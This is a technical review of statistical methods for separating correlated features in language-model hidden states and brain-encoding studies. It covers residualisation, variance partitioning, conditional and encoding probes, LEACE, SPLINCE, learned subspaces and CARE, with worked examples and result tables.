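When two features are correlated, either one could explain some of the same variance in the outcome. Residualising the second feature on the first assigns all of this shared variance to the first. He et al. removed words first, then syntax, then meaning, so part of the apparent importance of words could come from the order alone.

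### One outcome, two orders

Suppose that an outcome $y$, such as the activity at one electrode, is the sum of two features:

$$y = a + b$$

Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of $y$ is then $1+1+2(0.5)=3$, and its covariance with $a$ is $1+0.5=1.5$. A regression on $a$ alone explains

$$R^2_a = \frac{1.5^2}{1\times 3} = 75\%$$

Regressing $b$ on $a$ leaves $b-0.5a$, which has a variance of 0.75 and a covariance of 0.75 with $y$. This residual explains

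$$R^2_{b-0.5a} = \frac{0.75^2}{0.75\times 3} = 25\%$$

On these figures $a$ looks three times as important as $b$, although the two have the same role in the formula for $y$. If we start with $b$ instead, $b$ explains 75% and the residual of $a$ explains 25%. Each feature uniquely explains 25% of the variance, and the order determines which one gets credit for the 50% they share.

If two features have a correlation of $\rho$, the first one removed explains $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance and the residual of the second explains $(1-\rho)/2$. At a correlation of 0.9, these shares are 95% and 5%. If the correlation is negative, the first feature gets the smaller share. At −0.5, it explains 25% and the residual of the second explains 75%, because each feature partly offsets the effect of the other.

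### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

A classical result, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, describes what residualising does to the coefficients of a regression. A residualised predictor gets the same coefficient that the original predictor would get in a joint regression, which includes both predictors unaltered. To see why, let $\gamma$ be the slope from regressing $b$ on $a$, and let $r$ be the residual, so that $b=\gamma a+r$. Substituting this into the joint regression, with error $e$, gives

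$$y = \beta_a a + \beta_b b + e = (\beta_a+\gamma\beta_b)\,a + \beta_b r + e$$

The residual $r$ has the same coefficient, $\beta_b$, that $b$ had. The coefficient of $a$ changes, even though $a$ itself is unaltered, because it now includes the part of $b$'s effect that $a$ can predict. In the example, both coefficients are 1 in the joint regression, but residualising $b$ on $a$ raises the coefficient of $a$ to 1.5.

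Yan, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing Facts and Avoiding Biases*, illustrate the theorem with 14 observations. In a regression with three predictors, the third had a coefficient of −0.712. They then regressed both the outcome and the third predictor on the other two, and regressed one set of residuals on the other. The coefficient was again −0.712, but its standard error fell from 0.312 to 0.285 because the software counted only the two parameters of the last regression, not the two slopes used to compute the residuals. Correcting the count restores the original standard error.

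The theorem also helps in naming residuals. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* (Elman, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) examines a measure from Alzheimer's research. Researchers regress people's memory scores on a measure of brain atrophy and call the residual "resilience", meaning better memory than the state of the brain would suggest. In data from 839 people, memory had a correlation of 0.56 with the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, but the residual still had a correlation of 0.83 with the original memory score. When Elman and colleagues used the residual to predict later memory decline, its coefficient was the same as the memory score's coefficient in a regression that also included hippocampal volume. They argue that such a residual measures memory with hippocampal volume held constant, rather than a separate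 quality.

The same applies to the "reasoning" residual of He and colleagues. If both regressions use ordinary least squares and the same tokens, an encoding model trained on what remains of layer 30 after regressing it on layer 20 would learn the same coefficients that layer 30 gets in a joint model with layer 20. Ridge regression penalises coefficients of 1.5 and 1 more than 1 and 1, so the residualised and joint versions can make different predictions.

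### A warning from psycholinguistics

Researchers who study how people process words and sentences often have correlated predictors, and by 2012 many were residualising one predictor on another. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, found at least a dozen examples from that year in three leading journals. Some researchers did this to establish a predictor's "true" effect, or to correct the predictor for the influence of others.

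Wurm and Fisicaro show the consequences with data from ten people who each read seven sentences. They predicted reading time in seconds from the number of words in a sentence and the number of new arguments, which are roughly the people and things it introduces. The two predictors had a correlation of 0.70. Each cell below gives a coefficient, with its t-statistic in brackets.

| Regression | Words | New arguments |
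|---|---|---|
| Each predictor alone | 0.437 (4.86) | 1.512 (3.17) |
| Both predictors, unaltered | 0.317 (2.88) | 0.664 (1.57) |
| Words regressed on new arguments | 0.317 (2.88) | 1.512 (4.96) |
| New arguments regressed on words | 0.437 (5.52) | 0.664 (1.57) |

Residualising a predictor never changes its own result from the joint regression, as the theorem implies, but it does change the other predictor's result. For example, new arguments have no significant effect in the joint regression but a highly significant one when words are residualised. All three regressions with two predictors fit the data equally well, so the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

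The coefficient of 1.512 is a poor estimate of how much a new argument slows readers down in sentences of a given length, because sentences with more new arguments also tend to have more words, and the coefficient includes the extra time readers need for those words. Its t-statistic is also misleading, because the residualised word count absorbs some of the unexplained variation and makes the estimate look more precise.

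Wurm and Fisicaro simulated 10,000 datasets in which two predictors correlated at 0.75 and one was more weakly related to the outcome. The weaker predictor reached significance in 6% of the joint regressions, but in 62% of the regressions in which the stronger predictor had been residualised on it. Residualising each predictor on the other only reverses the sign of their correlation, from 0.696 to −0.696 in the reading data, so it does not make the comparison fair.

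Wurm and Fisicaro recommend a joint regression on the original predictors for most purposes. Residualising still has defenders in statistics, and *Enlarging of the sample to address multicollinearity* (2024) cites research on its advantages over ridge regression and principal components for handling correlated predictors. That defence can hold if a researcher wants the first coefficient to include the shared effect and interprets it that way.

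Residualised hidden states can still be useful despite the critique. Probing studies often use a residual as the only predictor, and residualising then does change the score. In the example, $b$ alone explains 75% of the variance and its residual explains 25%, which correctly measures what $b$ adds to $a$. It would be a mistake to compare that 25% with the 75% for $a$.

### Do shallow features dominate brain prediction?

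He and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they conclude that shallow features account for a disproportionate share of the match between language models and the brain. They base this conclusion on the higher correlations of the lexicon and syntax vectors.

No regression removed anything from the lexicon vector, so it gets the credit for any brain activity that layer 0 and a later layer could each predict. The syntax residual loses what layer 0 predicts but keeps what it shares with deeper layers. The reasoning residual comes last, so it gets no credit for variance it shares with other levels.

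Such a procedure can produce a steep hierarchy from features that are equally important. Suppose that $y$ is the sum of four features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. If we residualise each feature on all the earlier ones, they explain the following shares of the variance:

| Position in the order | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| First | 62.5% |
| Second | 20.8% |
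| Third | 10.4% |
| Fourth | 6.3% |

However, the order cannot account for all of the brain results. The lexicon vector had the greatest advantage from the order but predicted activity at far fewer electrodes than any of the residuals. Its high correlations at those electrodes could therefore reflect a strong response to words in a few places. Reversing the order, by regressing layer 0 on layers 6, 20 and 30 together, would test this. If the residual still predicted those electrodes best, the claim that words matter most there would be much stronger.

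### What a fixed order can justify

Starting with the early layers makes sense because a transformer computes layer 20 from layer 6 and never the reverse. Regressing layer 20 on layer 6 is meant to measure what layer 20 adds. The reverse regression would instead show what layer 6 contained that layer 20 has lost.

A known causal order can justify giving the shared variance to the first feature. Suppose $b=0.5a+r$ because $a$ partly causes $b$. Raising $a$ by 1 then raises $y$ by 1 directly and by another 0.5 through $b$. The coefficient of 1.5 is the total effect of $a$, which researchers often want to know.

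This argument applies to computations inside the model but not to brain recordings, because the model's layer 0 does not cause activity in the listener's brain. If layer 0 and layer 20 predict the same activity, the brain could be responding to the word, to its meaning in context or to both, and the order of the model's layers cannot show which.

Embeddings also predict grammatical category and much of a word's meaning, so the order of the layers doesn't show that the first vector contains only lexical information. When layer 0 goes first, this information counts as lexical, although linguists would call it partly syntactic and semantic.

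### Variance partitioning

The alternative to choosing an order is to report the shared variance separately. Variance partitioning does this by fitting a model to every combination of the feature sets and comparing their scores. For two sets $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{unique}(A) = R^2_{A,B} - R^2_B, \qquad \text{shared} = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{A,B}$$

In the first example, these give 100% − 75% = 25% for each feature and 75% + 75% − 100% = 50% for the shared part. The result is the same whichever feature is removed first.

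The number of models grows quickly, because $k$ feature sets have $2^k-1$ combinations. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* separates the contributions of single speech sounds, pairs and triples, which requires seven parts. The four layers that He and colleagues used would require 15. Researchers who need only the unique parts can fit the full model and refit it with one set left out at a time.

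Two of He's co-authors, Richard Antonello and Nima Mesgarani, later worked with two other researchers to apply variance partitioning to the same podcast recordings in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*. They compared the hidden states of three speech models, which process audio instead of text, with six sets of simpler features, ranging from the frequencies in the sound to yes-or-no answers about the meaning of each word. To combine sets of different sizes, they used banded ridge regression, which tunes a separate penalty for each set.

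The simpler features and the hidden states overlapped so much that removing either one first would have given a very one-sided picture. In the earliest layers, the simpler features accounted for more than 95% of the variance in brain activity that the hidden states explained, and in the latest layers for more than 75%. If the researchers had regressed the simpler features out of the late layers first, the speech models would have kept less than a quarter of their explained variance. In the opposite order, the simpler features would have lost much of theirs. In the middle and late layers, for example, the hidden states accounted for about 95% of the variance that the phonetic features explained.

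A feature's unique variance depends on which other features are in the model. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* (LeBel, Jain and Huth, 2021) used five feature sets to study the cerebellum, a brain region best known for its role in movement. Two of the sets described meaning, one for single words and one for words in context. When two sets overlap like this, each can have little unique variance even if meaning explains much of the total variance. Adding an exact copy of a feature to the model would reduce the unique variance of both to zero.

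The shared part can also be negative. If $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of −0.5 and $y=a+b$, each explains 25% of the variance in $y$ alone and together they explain 100%, so the shared part is −50%. A negative value can mean that the features mask each other's effects, but it can also come from estimation error.

Some studies, such as *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, report the square roots of these shares to put them on the same scale as correlations. Square roots make small contributions look larger, and they don't add up to the total. The shares of 25%, 25% and 50% become 0.50, 0.50 and 0.71.

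He and colleagues used the formula for unique variance to control for the timing of words and syllables. They subtracted the $R^2$ of a model with timing alone from that of a model with timing and a linguistic vector, then took the square root. They did not use the formula to separate the four linguistic vectors from one another. A joint model of all four layers would have 20,480 regressors for 5,136 words, so it would need a strong penalty or fewer dimensions. Residualising has a practical advantage here because researchers can learn the map between layers from a large amount of text for which they have no brain recordings.

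### Conditional probing

The same subtraction works for probes. A common way to test whether a hidden state encodes part of speech is to compare a probe on the state with a probe on the word's embedding. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out a flaw in this comparison. Suppose a state encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as whether *love* is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this state would do worse than one on the embedding, even though the state contains exactly the information that requires context.

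Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the embedding alone and another on the embedding and the hidden state together. The difference in their scores measures what the state adds:

$$\text{score}(\text{embedding},\ \text{state}) - \text{score}(\text{embedding})$$

With least squares and $R^2$ as the score, the gain from adding the state to a probe on the embedding is the state's unique variance. It equals the $R^2$ of a probe on the residual left after regressing the state on the embedding. Hewitt and colleagues used classifiers and measured the gain as the reduction in the probe's cross-entropy, in bits.

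They tested two early language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, to see whether part-of-speech information really fades in the later layers. The table gives the results for ELMo's two contextual layers. "Simple" is the difference in results between a probe on the hidden state alone and one on the embedding alone.

| Property | Simple, layer 1 | Simple, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
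|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, half of the apparent decline from layer 1 to layer 2 disappears. Across RoBERTa's 12 layers, the part-of-speech information already in the embedding faded, while the information added by context persisted into the deeper layers. The conditional score for sentiment in layer 1 is slightly lower than the simple score. This could not happen with ideal probes, so differences of 0.01 bits are probably within the method's error.

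Conditional probing could also help to determine whether the reasoning residual scores above chance on the meaning task because it contains new information or because the removal was incomplete. One could train a probe on layer 20 and another on layers 20 and 30 together, using the test sentences themselves. If the second probe did better on held-out sentences, layer 30 would contain new information about meaning that a linear probe can use. Otherwise, incomplete removal would be the more likely explanation.

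### The encoding probe

Conditional probing deals with one property at a time, and its scores for different properties are hard to compare. Shen and colleagues' encoding probe reverses the regression to put several features on a common scale. It predicts the hidden states from all the features together, then leaves out one set of features at a time. The resulting rise in unexplained variance is that set's unique contribution.

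Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT and to three versions of the speech model wav2vec2: the original, one fine-tuned to transcribe speech and one fine-tuned to identify speakers. They described about 100 hours of audiobooks with up to five feature sets: acoustics, speech sounds, speaker identity, syntax and word vectors. The ridge regressions used about 230,000 short audio frames for the speech models and 180,000 tokens for BERT.

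The results show that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much of the hidden state a feature explains. In the original wav2vec2, a linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the current speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet leaving out the speech sounds or the acoustics reduced the predictability of the hidden states more than leaving out the speaker did. In the version trained to identify speakers, the last four layers could be predicted almost entirely, but hardly at all when the speaker labels were left out. Probes could still recover speech sounds from these layers, although the sounds explained almost none of the variance.

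As in BERT, word vectors contributed more than syntax in the two speech models tested for grammar, though both features contributed less than in BERT. These are unique contributions, which exclude the variance that word vectors and syntax share. That overlap is not negligible, because a linear probe on the word vectors alone predicted part of speech with 63% accuracy.

Shen and colleagues advise caution about ranking the features, because larger feature sets tend to explain more. In the original wav2vec2, reducing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 left 57% of their contribution, and reducing them to 10 left 29%. Comparing the same feature across models is safer. They also tried shuffling a feature set instead of removing it and got nearly the same results, so the effect of removing a set is not explained by having fewer regressors.

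An encoding probe could also help describe what a residual contains. One could regress layer 30 on layer 20, then predict the residual from the current word, the preceding words, the position in the sentence and the sound, leaving out each in turn. If any of these features contributed substantially, that would show that the "reasoning" residual contains something other than reasoning.

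## Which other methods separate overlapping features?

Regressing one hidden state on another requires no annotation, but researchers then have to find out what the residual contains. In most other methods, researchers first choose the property they want to isolate and specify it through matched sentences, labels or altered training text. This makes the result easier to name, though each method handles correlated properties differently.

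### Averaging over matched sentences

If many sentences share a structure but differ in meaning, averaging their hidden states should cancel the meaning and leave the structure. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, used this idea to obtain syntactic vectors from GPT-2. For each sentence in a set of recorded stories, they generated ten others by replacing every word with one that had the same part of speech and grammatical role. "Not very happy", for example, could become "dimly so true". They treat the state at a given position in the $i$th generated sentence as a sum,

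$$x_i = s + z_i$$

where $s$ is the syntactic part that all the sentences share and $z_i$ is everything else. If the $z_i$ are independent and average zero, the average of $k$ states is $s$ plus noise with $1/k$ of the variance of $z_i$. With ten sentences, a tenth of the non-syntactic variance remains, but it comes from the generated sentences and not from the original.

Caucheteux and colleagues checked the averaged vectors with linear probes. Probes on the full GPT-2 states could predict a word's frequency, embedding, semantic category, part of speech and depth in the syntactic tree. Probes on the averaged vectors could predict only part of speech and syntactic depth.

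They define semantics as whatever remains after the syntactic part is removed, and concede that emotional tone and style would then count as semantics. The "reasoning" residual has the same weakness, since it is also named after what researchers hoped would remain.

Subtracting such an average is close to residualising on labels that give each sentence structure its own category. The remainder is uncorrelated with any function of the structure, even a nonlinear one. But the average also keeps any meaning that tends to accompany the structure. If the subjects of sentences are mostly people, averaging over many subjects leaves some trace of "person" in the syntactic vector. The method therefore attributes the variance that syntax and meaning share to syntax.

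*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* applies averaging to both sides, using DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. For each of about 2,000 short English sentences, the researchers computed a syntactic average over other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. They also computed a semantic average over translations of the sentence into six languages. To remove an average $m$ from a state $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

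$$x - \frac{x\cdot m}{m\cdot m}\,m$$

This makes each state perpendicular to its own average, but the two may still be correlated across sentences. The researchers therefore tested whether a linear classifier could identify the sequence of parts of speech, and whether a search by cosine similarity would place the sentence's paraphrase among the top three results. The table gives the best score at any layer.

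| Average removed | Identifying the structure | Finding the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Syntactic | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Semantic | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic, from a random sentence | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Semantic, from a random sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Each removal hurt performance on its intended task but not on the other, and the random averages did little harm. The syntactic removal was far more thorough, since the search still found two thirds of the paraphrases after the semantic removal.

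The researchers also measured how well the nearest neighbours of matched sentences agree. By this measure, removing the semantic average hardly affected syntactic similarity, but removing the syntactic average clearly reduced the similarity of paraphrases. They conclude that syntax is easier to isolate than meaning. The search results do not support this asymmetry, because removing the syntactic average made paraphrases slightly easier to find. In the central layers, the two averages together account for at most about 40% of the states' squared length.

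### Erasing a labelled property

Averaging requires new matched sentences for every sentence under study. LEACE instead learns a single transformation from labelled examples, which researchers can then apply to unlabelled text:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x-\bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average state and $W$ is the whitening matrix, which gives every direction a variance of 1. $P$ projects the whitened state onto the directions that covary with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result removes exactly the part of the state that covaries with the labels. *LEACE* proves that this transformation changes the states least on average among all linear transformations (with a constant) that achieve linear guardedness.

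For a single label, the formula becomes easier to interpret. Let $c$ be the vector of covariances between the label and each coordinate of the state, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the states. Then

$$r(x) = x - c\;\frac{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar x)}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

$\Sigma^{-1}c$ is the weight vector of a least-squares probe, and when the label has two values, $c$ points along the difference-in-means. LEACE therefore measures the property with the probe and subtracts it along the difference-in-means, and these two directions can be far apart.

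The earlier two-channel example shows why both are necessary. The first channel contains a signal plus a distractor and the second contains only the distractor, so the state is $(a+d,\ d)$. If $a$ and $d$ are independent with variance 1, then $c=(1,0)$ and the probe's weights are $(1,-1)$. The probe's output is exactly $a$, and LEACE leaves $(d,d)$. Deleting the difference-in-means direction outright would leave $(0,d)$, which also removes the distractor from the first channel.

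Such deletion is a common way to steer a model away from a concept. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that it is equivalent to LEACE when the hidden states are centred and whitened. Raw hidden states do not meet this condition.

Regressing the states on the label uses the same direction $c$ as LEACE but subtracts the true label instead of the probe's estimate of it. The results differ when the probe is imperfect. Suppose the state is a single number, $a+e$, where $e$ is unrelated to the label $a$. LEACE is applied to the sum alone, so it has to delete all of it, whereas regression on the label subtracts $a$ and leaves $e$.

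However, regression requires the label of every new example and can leak that label to nonlinear probes. LEACE cannot add label information, so EleutherAI recommends it for anyone who will train a deep network on the cleaned states. EleutherAI suspects that the label-based version is most useful for editing the states of a model whose weights stay fixed.

LEACE could not replace the regression of one hidden state on another. To remove everything in layer 30 that covaries with layer 20, it would have to delete every direction that covaries with any of layer 20's 5,120 coordinates. That would probably delete every direction in layer 30, leaving a constant. The regression avoids this because each token's layer-20 state is available to use as its label.

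The main experiment in *LEACE* tests whether language models use part-of-speech information. The researchers erased it from the input to every layer in turn, fitting each transformation on states already altered by the earlier erasures. For LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, so using that method would have greatly exaggerated the model's dependence on part of speech.

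LEACE may also exaggerate how much a model depends on part of speech. When it was used to erase part of speech from Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that lacked only part of speech should still beat that baseline, because it could use the words themselves. The erasure probably also removes some word identity, or produces states that later layers cannot process. Erasing random directions is a weak control for this. A better control would give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang did, and erase those tags.

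### Keeping a second property

If the unwanted property is correlated with one that researchers want to keep, LEACE weakens both. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition to prevent this. They called their method SPLICE, and later papers call it SPLINCE. It looks for the matrix $P$ that changes the states least while satisfying

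$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

where $\Sigma_{xz}$ holds the covariances of the state with the property to remove, and $\Sigma_{xy}$ those with the property to keep.

The effect is easy to see when the state is $(a,b)$, both properties have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The aim is to remove $b$ and keep $a$:

$$\text{LEACE: } \big(a-\tfrac12 b,\ 0\big) \qquad\quad \text{SPLINCE: } \tfrac43\big(a-\tfrac12 b\big)\cdot\big(1,\ \tfrac12\big)$$

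Both results contain only the quantity $a-\tfrac12 b$. SPLINCE enlarges it and spreads it over both coordinates, so that each coordinate keeps its original covariance with $a$, but it recovers none of the variance that $a$ shares with $b$. A new linear probe trained without a penalty would make the same predictions from either result, and Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds for any two projections that delete the same directions. The LEACE variant that Haijun He and colleagues tested on radiographs keeps more, but only by giving up guardedness over the whole population.

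SPLINCE can make a difference when the probe has a penalty or when the model's later weights stay fixed. Holstege and colleagues tested the second case by having Llama models continue sentences about professions with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, and keep facts, such as a waitress being a woman. Each number in the table is the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" grow when a profession's score rises by one unit.

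| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE retained more of the influence of facts. But in Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE raised the influence of facts well above its original level. This may be because it restores a covariance by amplifying what is left, as the factor of 4/3 in the example shows. A method can therefore preserve a covariance and still change the model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where interpretability researchers would often want to use it.

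### Learning separate subspaces

Researchers can look for new coordinates that separate two properties, instead of removing one of them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) multiply each sentence's state by a matrix $Q$ and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks, for syntax, meaning and everything else.

$Q$ was trained on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a generated sentence that had the same structure but different words. The training pulls each sentence towards its paraphrase in the meaning block and towards its structural match in the syntax block, and pushes it away from other sentences in both blocks.

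The researchers compared three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the coordinates, so it can separate syntax from meaning only if individual coordinates already specialise in one or the other. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, and an invertible matrix can stretch and tilt it as well.

The test used 627 new sentences, each with 70 paraphrases and 70 structural matches. Selectivity for syntax is the gap between the syntax block's success rate at retrieving structural matches and the meaning block's, divided by the syntax block's rate. Selectivity for meaning is the same calculation for paraphrases, with the blocks swapped. A score of 1 would mean that the wrong block never succeeds. The table uses only each sentence's nearest neighbour.

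| Matrix | Selectivity for syntax | Selectivity for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |

These scores are labelled Pythia 410M in the table's caption but GPT-2 XL in the text. Saha and colleagues separately describe strong separation in Pythia 410M, so the general finding does not depend on which label is right. A rotation separates syntax and meaning fairly well, although they do not occupy separate coordinates beforehand. The more flexible matrix improves the result for syntax but not for meaning. Even with that matrix, searching with the syntax block finds paraphrases about a third as often as searching with the meaning block.

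The blocks may still share information. Training discourages the syntax block from using anything that differs between structural matches, but a feature that is similar within both kinds of pair, such as sentence length, can help in both blocks. The training objective doesn't require the blocks to be uncorrelated across sentences. Saha and colleagues also note that paraphrases often share many words, so the meaning block may partly detect vocabulary.

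According to the abstract, syntax and meaning dissociate when one of the subspaces is removed, but the experiments on language models measure only retrieval. The researchers did remove subspaces from small recurrent networks trained on simple cognitive tasks, and removing one subspace impaired one task much more than the other. This happened even in networks where no group of individual neurons had this effect when removed. A similar test on a language model would be much better evidence that it uses the two subspaces separately.

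### Finding a direction that holds across contexts

CARE, the method that *Do You CARE to Generalize?* introduces, addresses a different problem. A probe trained in one context, such as simple sentences, may fail in another because it relied on something peculiar to the first. CARE therefore requires a context label for each training example as well as a label for the property. For a state $h$ from context $z$, it predicts the property from

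$$w_0\cdot h + w_z\cdot h + \text{constant}$$

where $w_0$ is a direction shared by all contexts and $w_z$ is a direction specific to context $z$. The method forces $w_z$ to be perpendicular to $w_0$ and trains both together. Researchers can then use the shared direction alone, or add the specific one if they know the context.

One test was to detect whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The two contexts were simple subjects, such as "The grandfather", and subjects with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". In the training data, 95% of singular subjects were simple and 95% of plural ones had a relative clause. The researchers then tested the probes on data with the same correlation, with no correlation, and with the correlation reversed. The table shows accuracy in percent at layer 10.

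| Probe | GPT-2: same | GPT-2: none | GPT-2: reversed | Gemma-2B: same | Gemma-2B: none | Gemma-2B: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| Logistic regression | 93.2 | 56.6 | 19.2 | 92.5 | 51.2 | 9.2 |
| CARE, shared direction | 99.4 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 94.3 | 82.0 | 68.5 |
| CARE, both directions | 99.7 | 92.0 | 85.9 | 93.3 | 54.3 | 12.8 |

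A probe that detected only relative clauses would score 95%, 50% and 5%, so the difference-in-means was detecting almost nothing else. Accuracy fell much less with the shared direction from CARE, although it still dropped by 15 to 26 points when the correlation reversed.

Adding the specific direction ruined the result in Gemma-2B. The specific directions probably captured the relative-clause cue during training, leaving the shared direction to detect number. This would also explain why joint training matters. The shared direction scored only 13.0% on the reversed GPT-2 test when it was learned first and the specific ones were added afterwards.

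CARE did less well at detecting harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B. The contexts were direct requests and requests disguised by role-play or similar tricks. At layer 10, the shared direction scored 44.5% on the reversed data, which is better than logistic regression's 33.6% but still below chance.

CARE can help only with contexts that someone has labelled, and a cue that predicts the property equally well in all of them will end up in the shared direction. CARE could still improve the study of Qwen2.5-14B, which used three reasoning benchmarks. Treating each benchmark as a context would produce a direction for what the three have in common. That direction would exclude cues found only in the sentences about wugs, but would not exclude a general signal of truth.

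### Restricting what a model can learn

All these methods are meant to separate information that a trained model has already mixed. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics* describes training new models on restricted text to prevent this mixing. The researchers prepared two versions of a collection of novels. One kept only the content words, and the other replaced every word and punctuation mark with its grammatical description, including its part of speech and place in the syntactic tree. They trained GPT-2 and GloVe from scratch on each version.

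Classifiers recovered the syntactic category of words from the syntactic models with over 95% accuracy, and the semantic category from the semantic models with over 80%. They also recovered syntactic categories from the semantic models well above chance, since a word such as *table* is usually a noun even when it stands alone.

The separation was good enough to give a more detailed picture of the brain than averaging had. Using averaging, Caucheteux and colleagues had found that syntax and meaning share a widespread network. The restricted models, tested on scans of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*, also predicted activity in largely the same regions, but the locations that each predicted best differed, particularly in the left hemisphere. To measure the overlap, the researchers took the top 10% of locations for syntax and for meaning, and divided the number in both sets by the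 number in either. For GPT-2, the result was 0.20 in the left hemisphere and 0.60 in the right, compared with about 0.05 expected for two random sets of this size.

This guarantee is stronger than zero covariance because the syntactic model never receives the words, so even a nonlinear probe cannot recover more about them than their grammatical descriptions reveal. However, the restricted models are not parts of an ordinary language model, and some information is missing from both. "The boy kissed the girl" and "The boy was kissed by the girl" contain the same content words in the same order, so the semantic model cannot distinguish them. The syntactic model can distinguish active from passive but has no information about who is involved. Neither represents who kissed whom. The approach also does not extend easily to reasoning, because it is hard to see how anyone could remove only the inferences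 from a text.

### How the methods compare

None of these methods reports shared variance separately, as variance partitioning does. In the table, "for fitting" means that new text needs no labels.

| Method | Labels needed | Linear? | Shared variance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressing a state on an earlier one | None | Yes | Goes to the earlier state | The residual's contents are unknown |
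| Regressing a state on labels | For every example | Yes | Goes to the labelled property | Can leak the label to nonlinear probes |
| Averaging matched sentences | Matches for every sentence | Average and subtraction are | Goes to the averaged property | Leaves much of the state unexplained |
| LEACE | For fitting | Yes | Removed with the property | Nonlinear probes may still find the property |
| SPLINCE | For fitting, for two properties | Yes | Removed, and the rest amplified | Can exaggerate the property it keeps |
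| Learned subspaces | Matched sentences for fitting | Yes | Can appear in both blocks | Tested only by retrieval in language models |
| CARE | For fitting, for property and context | Yes | Partly kept out of the shared direction | Covers only labelled contexts |
| Restricted training text | Grammatical annotation of all text | No | Can appear in both models | Describes new models, not the original |
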